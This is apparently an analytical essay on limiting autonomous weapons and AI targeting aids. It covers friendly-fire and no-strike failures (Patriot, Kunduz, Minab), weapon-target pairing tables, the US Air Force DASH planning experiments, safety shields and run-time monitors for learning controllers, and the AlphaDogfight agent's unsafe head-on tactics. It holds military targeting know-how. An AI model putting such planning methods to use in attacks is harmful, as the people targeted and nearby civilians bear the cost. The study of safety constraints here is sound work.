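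Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Patriot software classified objects this way based partly on their flight path and partly on their failure to answer a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The flight-path limits had to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile, not only those that Iraq was likely to have. A fast aircraft descending towards an airfield near the battery could fall within these limits, as the Tornado did. The exact limits do not appear to be public.

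Official inquiries in both countries found that the crew had followed their rules, but they differed on the cause. US Central Command blamed a faulty IFF transponder on the Tornado, Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted at the time. The British board of inquiry considered the IFF failure a contributory factor. According to the defence minister Caplin (2004), it found that the immediate cause was the battery misidentifying the aircraft while following its self-defence rules. His statement also named the "wide classification criteria" for anti-radiation missiles, which The Register (2004) quoted. If these criteria were the main cause, rather than the transponder, then every friendly aircraft with a broken transponder was in danger, and the library needs fixing rather than the aircraft.

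The British account is better supported, because the Defense Science Board also found that the IFF system generally worked very badly and had often done so in training exercises. A rule that treats silence as a sign of hostility is unsafe if friendly aircraft often fail to respond. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the British inquiry identified firing doctrine and training as key factors, and that the battery was in autonomous mode. Here "autonomous" meant that the battery was working without its normal connection to headquarters, so its crew had less information with which to question the label.

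On 2 April a Patriot system's software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the system shot it down, killing the pilot. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy air-defence system.

Even a tiny error rate was too high, as the Board's figures show. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, a rate of less than 1 in 20,000 sorties. But the Patriots also engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so 2 of these 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the field had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

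Operators could in principle have overruled the software. But according to MIT Technology Review, they saw its conclusions as icons on a screen, and an icon shows how an aircraft has been classified but not how uncertain the classification is. The Board found that the system ran largely automatically and that the crews had learned to trust it, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Their training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, according to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had weakened. The Board recommended more operator control, better IFF, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A safe corridor is a deny-list entry based on location, so it can protect an aircraft even when the software has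 mislabelled it.

### How forces compile no-strike lists

A no-strike list typically covers hospitals, schools, places of worship, cultural sites, embassies, refugee camps and other protected places. Intelligence staff find them in maps, satellite images and existing databases, and aid organisations often send the coordinates of their own buildings. Each entry gives the site's location and function. Before an attack, staff compare the planned aim point with the list and estimate whether the blast would reach anything on it. US and NATO forces also keep a restricted target list of lawful targets they may attack only under certain conditions, such as at night or with a small warhead.

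In the NATO process that Sari describes, a proposed target goes through research, an intelligence quality check and formal validation. Staff then put it on the target list, the restricted list or the no-strike list. Just before an attack, the people carrying it out must still positively identify the object as the one approved. Sari notes that British doctrine requires constant review of target lists, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals require continual reassessment even after approval.

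A building's legal protection does not depend on whether it is on a no-strike list. An unlisted school is still a civilian object under Article 52(2), so leaving it off the list does not make it a lawful target. A listed hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to commit harmful acts and ignores a warning to stop. For people, the list is a reminder added to a general rule, but software that has no other way to apply that rule cannot distinguish an unlisted school from any other unlisted building.

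Coordinates make a no-strike list easy to check, because a computer can measure the distance from an aim point to every entry almost instantly. But fixed coordinates only cover things that stay in place. To avoid striking an ambulance, a column of refugees or a field hospital that has recently moved, the system needs either constant updates or a sensor that can recognise them.

### Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, had sent US forces the hospital's coordinates a few days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, explains how the crew came to fire on it despite the listing.

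The aircraft took off early to support troops who had reported an attack, so its crew left without a full briefing and without the no-strike list loaded. Equipment that should have sent them updates in flight then failed. Their intended target was an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. The crew moved away to avoid a missile. The aircraft's targeting system was less accurate at the longer range, and the building's coordinates led them to an open field. They looked nearby for something that fitted the description they had been given, and found the hospital. When the aircraft later moved closer, the coordinates led to the correct building, but the crew kept to the hospital because it seemed to match the description.

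Headquarters had one more chance to stop the attack about a minute before it began, when the gunship's crew reported the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry, and the gunship fired for roughly half an hour.

The deny-list was therefore correct, and it failed because nobody applied it. Software could have prevented this error more easily than many others, by blocking fire on any point inside a listed compound until someone gave a reason to override the entry. The aircraft would have needed an up-to-date copy of the list. A designer also has to decide what the weapon should do if that copy is missing. A weapon that fires as usual has no list to check its target against, like the Kunduz crew, but one that holds fire can leave troops without the support they have called for when a data link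 fails.

### Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Several accounts agree, however, that the target data was out of date.

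The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. A fence went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, and the building gained public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. Defense Intelligence Agency data still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers reportedly used that data to produce the strike coordinates without checking it against current images. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used images about seven years old.

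This was a failure of an allow-list. The site was listed as a military facility, the entry had been wrong for about nine years, and people approved the strike because of it. Whether the school was also on a no-strike list does not appear to be publicly known. If it was, comparing the two lists would have exposed the contradiction. Otherwise, the no-strike list had the same gap as the database its compilers probably used.

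Human checks had also weakened. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that several of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had been cut by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Some staff expected Maven, the software that combined intelligence for planning the strikes, to flag stale information. Its maker, Palantir, denies responsibility for the underlying data and sees no evidence that its software was at fault. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources, who describe a somewhat different failure. They say the targeting platform did warn officials to recheck old intelligence, but officials ignored the warnings to save time. Both accounts may be true, since a system can warn that an entry is old without detecting that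 it is wrong.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that pace made any weakness in the data more dangerous. If 1 entry in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target among 1,000 is 63 per cent. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent would require an error rate of about 1 in 19,500. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike that day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

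People approved the coordinates that the missiles flew to, and no autonomous weapon chose the school. But an autonomous planner that drew its permitted targets from the same database would have had the same error in its list, and a more accurate missile or a faster planner would not have corrected it.

### Weapons that recognise what they must not hit

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, who work on military AI and its ethics in Australia, have proposed a safeguard that checks the target itself. They would fit weapons with software that recognises protected objects, signs of surrender, and protected symbols such as the red cross and red crescent. The software would divert or call off the attack if it detected any of these. A person would still choose the target. Scholz and Galliott call this "minimally just AI", to distinguish it from a more ambitious kind that would determine whether an attack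 was permissible.

The software can stop an attack but not start one, so its errors differ in kind from those of a target library. Suppose that without the software a force would carry out 1,000 strikes, 2 of them on protected objects by mistake. If the software recognises 80 per cent of protected objects and mistakes 1 per cent of lawful targets for protected ones, it will prevent 1.6 of the 2 mistakes on average and call off about 10 lawful strikes. Most commanders would probably accept that if they could carry out the lawful strikes an hour later, but perhaps not if the 10 included strikes on launchers about to fire.

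The proposal works best where a protected object carries a standard mark that the weapon's sensors can detect. Central Command's investigators concluded that the hospital at Kunduz had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night. As far as is known, the school at Minab had no protective emblem, though software trained to recognise schools might have identified it by its painted walls and sports field. A missile that navigates only by coordinates would need a suitable camera to use such software.

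Signs of surrender are harder to recognise because, as the ICRC observes, there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, and others only as a wish to negotiate. A sensor can also mistake a soldier who is laying down a rifle for one who is about to shoulder it. Software that recognised only the standard gestures could miss a wounded man who waves at nobody in particular.

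Critics can also point to deception and overconfidence. An enemy could paint red crosses on ammunition lorries, which the law already forbids. A commander who discovered the trick might switch the software off, and real ambulances would then lose its protection. There is some evidence for the danger of overconfidence from Minab, where staff reportedly expected their software to find errors that it missed. If commanders check less carefully because the weapon has a last safeguard, mistaken strikes could rise from 2 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000. Software that stopped 80 per cent of them would then leave 2 in 1,000, as many as there were without it. These objections count against relying on the safeguard in place of other checks, but they are much weaker against adding it to a weapon that people would have fired anyway.

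### Classes of target and specific objectives

The ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would reduce the need for such recognition by limiting what goes into the library. These objects are typically easier to tell apart from civilian ones than other military objectives are. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that seeks the signature of a military submarine, but a weapon that targets utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike families fleeing in similar trucks. The ICRC adds that present practice already mostly follows the limit, which would make it easier to adopt before weapons with broader libraries arrive.

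All five of the patrol aircraft's target types would meet the limit. It would still not have saved the Tornado, because anti-radiation missiles are military objectives by nature and the aircraft was mislabelled as one. The limit restricts what designers may put in the library, but they must still ensure that the sensor applies the entries correctly.

Any library of target types also raises a legal question, because the law of war forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. An operator who launches a Harpy has approved a class of radars but may not know where any of them is, so it is disputed whether the attack has a specific objective when it begins.

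On the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, and people must complete the legal assessments by then. The commander need not know which radar the weapon will hit, but she must make sure that every strike it could carry out while it is active, anywhere in its area, would be lawful. If she can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, the attack is indiscriminate. A class of targets can therefore be specific enough only under tight limits on place, time and type of target.

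Sari disagrees about the timing. He argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object about to be hit, so nobody can complete it before that object has been found. He divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that this is the object the weapon will strike. With Harpy, the operator makes the legal decision in advance for the whole class of targets, and the weapon carries out much of the other three steps. He thinks weighing civilian harm against military advantage also has to wait until the object has been found, because the harm depends on what is next to the particular radar.

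The two positions differ on who may carry out a legal duty. The ICRC holds that only people can, so they must finish before launch, and the weapon's freedom must be limited enough for them to foresee every outcome. If Sari is right, approval at launch is never sufficient alone, and either the machine must do part of the verification or a person must stay in contact to do it. His reading fits existing military doctrine, which calls for a fresh identification just before firing. But it leaves a gap when a weapon can identify a radar but cannot assess the houses around it. On the coast with 10 hostile radars and 200 other transmitters, the medium threshold would produce about two wrong matches. Under the ICRC's test, the commander should not launch, because she can expect these errors. Under Sari's, she would also have to show that the aircraft could do everything feasible to verify each match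 as it occurred, and it cannot use a library of radar signals to detect people living beside the mast.

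## Permitted pairings of weapons and targets

A target library limits what a weapon may attack, but the harm from an attack also depends on the weapon. An attack on a radar beside a clinic may be acceptable with a small missile but not with a large bomb. Drafters can control the choice of weapon with a table that lists which weapons a planner may assign to each target.

### The assignment problem

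Researchers have studied the weapon-target assignment problem since the 1950s. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, applies it to defending important sites against air attack. Each target i has a value v(i), and a weapon of type j has a probability p(i,j) of destroying it. The planner chooses x(i,j), the number of weapons of type j to fire at target i. If each shot hits or misses independently, the target survives with probability

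S(i) = (1 − p(i,1))^x(i,1) × (1 − p(i,2))^x(i,2) × …

with one factor for each type of weapon. The planner looks for the assignment that minimises the summed value of the surviving targets, v(1)S(1) + v(2)S(2) + …, without using more weapons than it has.

Suppose an aircraft has one bomb and one small missile, and faces a radar worth 10 and a launcher worth 6. The bomb has a 0.9 chance of destroying the radar and a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher. The missile has a 0.5 chance against the radar and a 0.6 chance against the launcher.

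| Assignment | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|
| Bomb on radar, missile on launcher | 3.4 |
| Missile on radar, bomb on launcher | 6.2 |
| Both on radar | 6.5 |
| Both on launcher | 10.5 |

The planner chooses the first row. If the commander forbids only the pairing of the bomb with the radar, the planner chooses the second row instead, which changes the targets of both weapons. The bomb now falls on the launcher, so if the launcher is closer to houses than the radar is, the prohibition may make the attack more dangerous.

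The weapon-target assignment problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and planners often settle for a good assignment instead of the best one.

### The pairing table

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Decision Makings for Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment*, model a defence that fires in several stages and checks the results after each. Their table f(i,j,t) contains 1 if weapon i can engage target j in stage t, and 0 if it cannot. The constraint is

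x(i,j,t) ≤ f(i,j,t)

so a 0 in the table forces the planner to assign no weapon to that pair. Their software first collects the pairs marked 1 and then builds assignments only from those. Other constraints limit how many targets a weapon can engage at once, how many weapons may go to one target and how much ammunition each weapon has.

Xin and colleagues use the table mainly for time windows, because a weapon can reach a moving target only during part of its flight. A commander's permissions can take the same form. If g(i,j,t) is 1 for a permitted pair and 0 for a forbidden one, the constraint becomes x ≤ f × g, so the planner may use a pair only if it is both feasible and permitted. When a new weapon is fitted, its entries in g default to 0 under an allow-list and 1 under a deny-list.

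Xin and colleagues point out that using another effective weapon always improves their objective, so the best plan uses every permitted pair unless another constraint prevents it. Norkin and *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), which divides the planning among a network of armed platforms, also consider objectives that count the cost of weapons. Against the radar worth 10, a second bomb adds 0.9 to the expected value destroyed and a third adds 0.09. If each bomb costs 0.5, the planner will assign two. None of these objectives includes harm to civilians, so a planner built on them would reduce that harm only if a constraint required it to.

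Each factor added to the table multiplies the number of entries. The patrol aircraft's weapons, target types and approaches already need 90 entries. Each yes-or-no condition, such as whether there is cloud or whether civilians are nearby, doubles the number if drafters treat every combination separately, so three conditions give 720 entries and ten give 92,160. Norkin's spatial version of the problem also distinguishes the positions of weapons and targets. With 20 weapon types, 50 target types, 10 launch positions and 100 target positions, the table would have a million entries.

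The table would be too large to fill in by hand, so drafters would write general rules, such as "no bombs within 500 metres of a school", and software would expand them into entries. A mistake in one rule can therefore put the wrong value in thousands of entries.

Listing weapon-target pairs takes far fewer entries than listing complete plans. If each of ten weapons can be assigned to one of ten targets or left unused, there are 100 possible pairs and about 26 billion possible plans. But like any list of single actions, a list of pairs misses harm that comes from a combination, such as destroying both bridges that supply a town.

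### Three strike packages

Suppose a planner may use one of three strike packages against a target worth 10. Each package's score is the target's value times the hit probability, minus the cost of the weapons. The score does not include expected civilian harm, and the numbers are invented.

| Package | Hit probability | Cost | Planner's score | Expected civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 0.90 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 4 |
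| Pair of rockets | 0.91 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 5 |
| Small missile | 0.50 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.5 |

With no restrictions, the planner chooses the bomb. If the commander forbids the bomb because of the danger to civilians, the planner switches to the rockets. The score falls by only 0.2 points, but expected harm rises from 4 to 5. The rockets are equivalent to the bomb by effect, so the ban increases the danger to the civilians it was meant to protect. An allow-list containing only the missile cuts expected harm to 0.5, but the score falls to 4.7 and the target survives half the time.

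Whether that is a good trade depends on how much weight she gives to harm. If each unit of harm subtracts k points, the bomb is worth 8.5 − 4k to her, the rockets 8.3 − 5k and the missile 4.7 − 0.5k. The missile is better than the bomb if k is above about 1.09. The value of 10 should include any lives that destroying the target would save, or this comparison will make the missile look better than it is.

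She could also put k into the planner's score. If k is below 0.8, the planner still switches to the rockets when she forbids the bomb. Between 0.8 and 1.09, it switches from the bomb to the missile, and expected harm falls from 4 to 0.5. Above 1.09, it chooses the missile whether or not the bomb is forbidden. The same deny-list entry can therefore raise harm, lower it or have no effect, depending on the objective.

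The loss from the missile-only list also depends on how many missiles the planner may fire. Suppose the limit is five, misses are independent and harm adds up. Firing all five together gives a 97 per cent chance of a hit, a score of 8.2 and expected harm of 2.5. Firing one at a time and stopping after a hit uses fewer than two missiles on average. This raises the score to 9.1, above that of a single bomb, and cuts expected harm to about 1. Firing one at a time works only if the target stays in place and a sensor can detect whether it has been destroyed. An entry in a pairing table should therefore state how many weapons the planner may use and whether it must check the result between shots.

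### Air strikes and night raids in Afghanistan

Human planners can also switch methods when an order restricts one. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, issued a directive that allowed air strikes on homes only in limited circumstances. The UN mission there attributed 359 civilian deaths to air strikes in 2009 and 171 in 2010. Meanwhile, troops carried out many more night raids, entering homes after dark to capture or kill suspected insurgents.

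*The Cost of Kill/Capture* (2011), by Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office, cites public statistics suggesting that the number of raids rose fivefold between February 2009 and December 2010. It also cites NATO's force, which reported 1,700 raids in about three months from December 2010, an average of 19 a night, and a senior US military adviser, who said in April 2011 that there could be as many as 40 on some nights.

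The orders left this route open. In his 2009 directive, McChrystal told troops to take account of local women's sensitivities and to raid alongside Afghan forces, according to the Open Society Foundations. He issued another directive specifically on raids in 2010, but according to Small Wars Journal, it mainly governed how troops coordinated and carried them out, and did not restrict the raids themselves.

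That does not show that the limits on air strikes caused the rise. The fivefold increase is measured from five months before the 2009 directive, so some of it may have happened before the directive. An earlier paper supported by the Open Society Institute found that raids had not noticeably decreased after July 2009 and had spread to new areas such as Kunduz, which is weaker evidence that the limits caused the rise than a sudden jump would have been. Air strikes also increased again in late 2010, but they would have stayed low if raids had simply replaced them.

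Raids also increased for other reasons. The number of troops grew throughout 2010, and surveillance aircraft and other intelligence equipment arrived from Iraq. A former State Department official told Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office that commanders were under pressure to find targets because raids had become a measure of success. Military officials also believed that raids worked, and valued them because they required few troops. Amrullah Saleh, a former head of Afghan intelligence, told Frontline that he had encouraged more raids because they were the most useful way to hurt the enemy.

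Raids and air strikes were only partly interchangeable. A raid could replace a planned strike on an insurgent commander's house, but not an urgent strike to help soldiers under fire, and most raids aimed to capture people instead of killing them. The limits on air strikes may have made raids more attractive in some cases, but the evidence does not show how many, and the other causes could explain much of the rise in raids. Better evidence would be records of commanders who could not get approval for a strike and then ordered a raid on the same target.

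The raids show that a method can become safer per use yet do more harm in total. NATO's force claimed to get its target in 8 out of 10 raids by 2011, and Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office found that intelligence had improved and civilian casualties had fallen. But at 19 raids a night, a 20 per cent failure rate meant almost 4 failures a night. If there were about 4 raids a night before the fivefold rise, even a 50 per cent failure rate would have meant only 2. In some failed raids the target had already left, and even successful raids could lead to the detention of other people in the house. According to the two organisations, the growth in raids put many more civilians at risk than the earlier intelligence mistakes had.

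### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested software that suggests pairings to people. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, developers get about two weeks to build planning tools alongside the crews who will use them. The first experiment took place in April 2025. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the team behind it, told Breaking Defense that the software's errors were "on par with human error" after a week of programming.

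In DASH 2, in July 2025, six industry teams and one military team built software to "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon against an identified target. The teams watched crews do this without help, built and tested their tools, and then compared people working alone with people using the software. DASH 3, in September, moved on to complete courses of action, which could also include routes, refuelling and support from other aircraft. Crews from Canada and the United Kingdom also took part.

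| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time for people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Workable share, software | 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |
| Workable share, people alone | Described as similar to the software | 48% |

The official and press accounts of DASH 2 seem to describe two different experiments. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software generated 30 times more options than people did and was about as accurate. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team running the experiments, says that the software produced 10 options while people produced 3, and that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable".

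Part of the difference comes from what each account measures. Comparing 16 minutes with eight seconds gives a factor of 120. Breaking Defense divided the number of options by the time taken and got a factor of 400. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team by then, as giving a factor of 16. These figures could all be correct if they compare different tools or stages of the work, but the published accounts lack the detail needed to check. The official release also highlights two companies whose tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

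The accounts of accuracy also conflict less than they seem to. Software could match a human crew and still make many mistakes, because people often make mistakes too. In DASH 3, only 48 per cent of the options that people produced were workable, though the task was different and the figure cannot simply be applied to DASH 2. The official release itself mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and estimates that one change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* shows that the sharper criticism also came from an official, a general who gave more attention to the failures when answering reporters' questions than the prepared release did.

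At this volume, even a fairly accurate tool produces many invalid solutions. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not. At 97 per cent, 180 would still be invalid. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check them all. The two companies' tools ranked their solutions, so a crew could check only the first few. This helps only if the ranking accounts for whatever makes a solution invalid.

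DASH 3 is better evidence that software can help, although its main comparison favours the software by setting the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, against people in general, at 48 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the scenario was not typical of Air Force training, so the crews may have done worse than they would in their normal work. One participant told Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions", which gave crews a good starting point. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning made-up or irrelevant answers.

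The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with a larger experiment that combined several tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes another DASH experiment in July, in which teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and to generate courses of action. Neither experiment seems to have produced a public figure for the share of workable options.

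### Permitted pairings that fail

General Claude's example of a bad option was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather. Cloud can block the heat the weapon needs to detect, so it may never find a target it could easily hit on a clear day. A pairing table that covers only weapons and targets, not weather, would permit the strike in both cases. Breaking Defense describes the errors in DASH 2 as subtle ones like this, which take more expertise to notice than an absurd suggestion would.

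Suppose the bomb in the three-package example has an infrared seeker, and cloud cuts its hit probability from 0.90 to 0.10. Its true score is now 0.5, while the rockets, which do not need infrared, still score 8.3. A planner without weather data still gives the bomb 8.5 and ranks it first. It is better to account for the weather, either by lowering the hit probability or by setting the pair's entry in the feasibility table f to 0 while the cloud lasts, than to remove the bomb from the table, which would also rule it out on clear days.

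DASH 3 does not show that the developers solved this problem. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully simulate weather, so people added some effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. A tool could reach 97 per cent in those conditions without learning which sensors work through cloud.

A lack of available weapons or fuel can cause the same kind of failure, although General Claude's examples concerned weather and sensors. A table may still permit the small missile against radars after the aircraft has fired its last one, or a tanker may have left before the bomber that needs its fuel arrives. Stock limits and time windows handle these cases in the assignment problem, but only if someone keeps them up to date. If four inputs, such as weather, fuel, ammunition and target position, are each current 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four are current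 only 81 per cent of the time.

In the DASH experiments, a person made the final decision and could reject an unworkable option. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues for starting with narrow uses, where people still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. Without its link, the patrol aircraft would have to check for unworkable options itself. If it cannot tell whether cloud covers the target, it could hold fire, or descend to look if its permitted manoeuvres include a lower approach.

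## Permitted manoeuvre sets

Even if the patrol aircraft uses only permitted weapons on permitted targets, it can cause harm by how it moves. It might stray across a border, or fly at a warship so directly that the crew opens fire. Designers can limit its movements with a manoeuvre set, which lists the turns, climbs, speeds and approaches it may use. A fixed set is rarely enough, because a left turn that is harmless ten kilometres from a border may be disastrous at 500 metres. The software therefore has to work out at every step which moves are safe.

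### Masks, shields and run-time monitors

A mask removes the forbidden moves before the planner chooses, so the planner scores only the permitted ones. Masking is easy when there are a few separate moves, such as up, down, left and right. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark of ways to keep learning systems within safety rules, notes that researchers had mainly used masking in grid worlds and games. An aircraft can take any heading, so a mask has to rule out ranges of headings, and those ranges change as the aircraft flies.

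A shield enforces a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on shields for other kinds of software. Developers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, never or at the next step, and supply a simplified model of how the surroundings can change. An algorithm then solves a game between the machine and its surroundings, assuming that the surroundings change in the worst way the model allows. It finds every state from which the machine can keep following the rule, and the shield permits only moves that are sure to lead to one of those states. The shield can act as a mask by giving the planner a list of safe moves to choose from, or it can check the planner's choice and replace that choice only if it is unsafe.

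A run-time monitor lets the planner operate until the machine gets close to danger, then switches control to a simpler controller that engineers trust. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, called Simplex, the simpler controller keeps control permanently. The paper's version can hand control back, and it retrains the neural network that the monitor overruled. Similar software on the F-16 fighter takes over from a human pilot who does not react to an impending crash and steers the aircraft away, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

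Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shield to interfere as little as possible, so it forbids only moves that could lead to a breach of the rule. In effect, it converts a short deny-list of states the machine must never reach into an allow-list of next moves. It therefore keeps the main weakness of a deny-list. A shield whose only rule concerns the border will let the aircraft fly through a flock of geese or a few metres over a fishing boat.

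### One step near a border

Suppose the patrol aircraft is flying straight at a border it must not cross, 900 metres away. It covers 600 metres in each ten-second step. At the start of a step it can keep straight on, turn gently by 22.5 degrees or turn hard by 45 degrees. Without the border, the planner would select straight on because the best view of the coast is ahead.

| Move | Distance to the border after this step | Can the aircraft still avoid crossing? | Planner's score |
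|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 300 m | No | 10 |
| Gentle turn | 346 m | Yes | 9 |
| Hard turn | 476 m | Yes | 6 |

None of these moves crosses the border in the next ten seconds, so a mask that checked only the next position would permit all three. But if the aircraft flies straight on, even a hard turn in the following step will carry it another 424 metres towards the border, with only 300 metres left. After a gentle turn, a hard turn uses 230 of the remaining 346 metres, and another hard turn points the aircraft away from the border. The shield therefore blocks only flying straight on. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

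If the planner submits its moves in order of preference, the shield picks the first safe one, which is the gentle turn, and the score falls by 1 point. If the planner submits only one move, the shield substitutes a safe move that its designers fixed in advance. That could be the hard turn, which lowers the score by 4 points.

The shield also has to allow for the worst conditions in its model. A wind of 10 metres per second towards the border would carry the aircraft another 100 metres in each step. A gentle turn would then leave 246 metres, and the hard turn after it would use 330. If the model includes such a wind, only an immediate hard turn is safe, and the shield will permit nothing else, even on a calm day. The proof holds only if the surroundings behave as the model assumes. If the real wind is 30 metres per second, which the model does not include, the aircraft may cross the border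 even though the shield has worked correctly.

### What the restrictions cost

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small simulations of robots on grids, a car driving around a block, a submarine in a video game and a hot-water tank. The shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the submarine game, the shield kept the agent from breaking two rules about when to surface and did not affect its performance.

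The details of the shield mattered more in the larger of the two grids, where the robot had to avoid a moving opponent. The robot found the best route only when it could submit three moves in order of preference and was not penalised for those the shield rejected. Otherwise, it found a worse route.

These results probably understate how much performance a military machine would lose. A car loses points when it hits a wall, so a shield that keeps it off the wall also helps its score. The border rule instead blocks the move that the planner scores highest, and following the rule earns no points in return. The simulations were also simple enough for a computer to build the shields for the grids, the car and the tank in about two seconds or less.

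*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares masking with two ways of correcting a choice after the planner has made it. Replacement swaps an unsafe move for a safe one, while projection changes it to the nearest safe one. Replacement performed best in the benchmark. One reason may be that projection can leave the machine at the edge of what is safe. The survey suggests learning how far inside that edge to aim. It also calls for common benchmarks and more research, so its ranking may not hold for aircraft.

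Shielding has another drawback after training ends. If the planner earns the usual reward whenever the shield corrects it, it never learns to avoid unsafe moves. Penalising it for those moves helps, but does not guarantee that it will stop choosing them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield that replaces moves must stay on during use. If an engineer switched the shield off to save computing power, the planner could behave much worse than it did in testing.

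The patrol time lost to a run-time monitor depends mostly on how long the simpler controller stays in charge. Suppose the monitor switches to the simpler controller at random moments, on average once for each hour that the planner flies, and the simpler controller can only circle at a safe distance. If the planner gets control back after two minutes, the patrol loses about 3 per cent of its time. If the simpler controller keeps control for the rest of the patrol, as in the traditional Simplex design, a four-hour patrol loses about 75 per cent on average.

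### The AlphaDogfight winner

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to explore whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, as *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains. Eight teams built agents to fly simulated F-16s. In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems' agent beat the other agents and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

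DARPA's announcement credits "aggressive and precise maneuvers" but does not describe them. The Center for Public Integrity reports that in the rounds against other agents, Heron's agent immediately turned towards its opponent, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the agent's winning tactic against the human pilot was to manoeuvre hard from the outset for high-angle gunshots.

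US pilots are not allowed to train this way. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) requires an attacker to stop any gun attack at an aspect of more than 135 degrees once the aircraft are within 9,000 feet of each other. Aspect is the attacker's position relative to the target, from 0 degrees directly behind the tail to 180 degrees directly in front of the nose. The manual also sets a minimum separation of 500 feet for most fighter training, five times the distance at which Heron's agent sometimes turned away.

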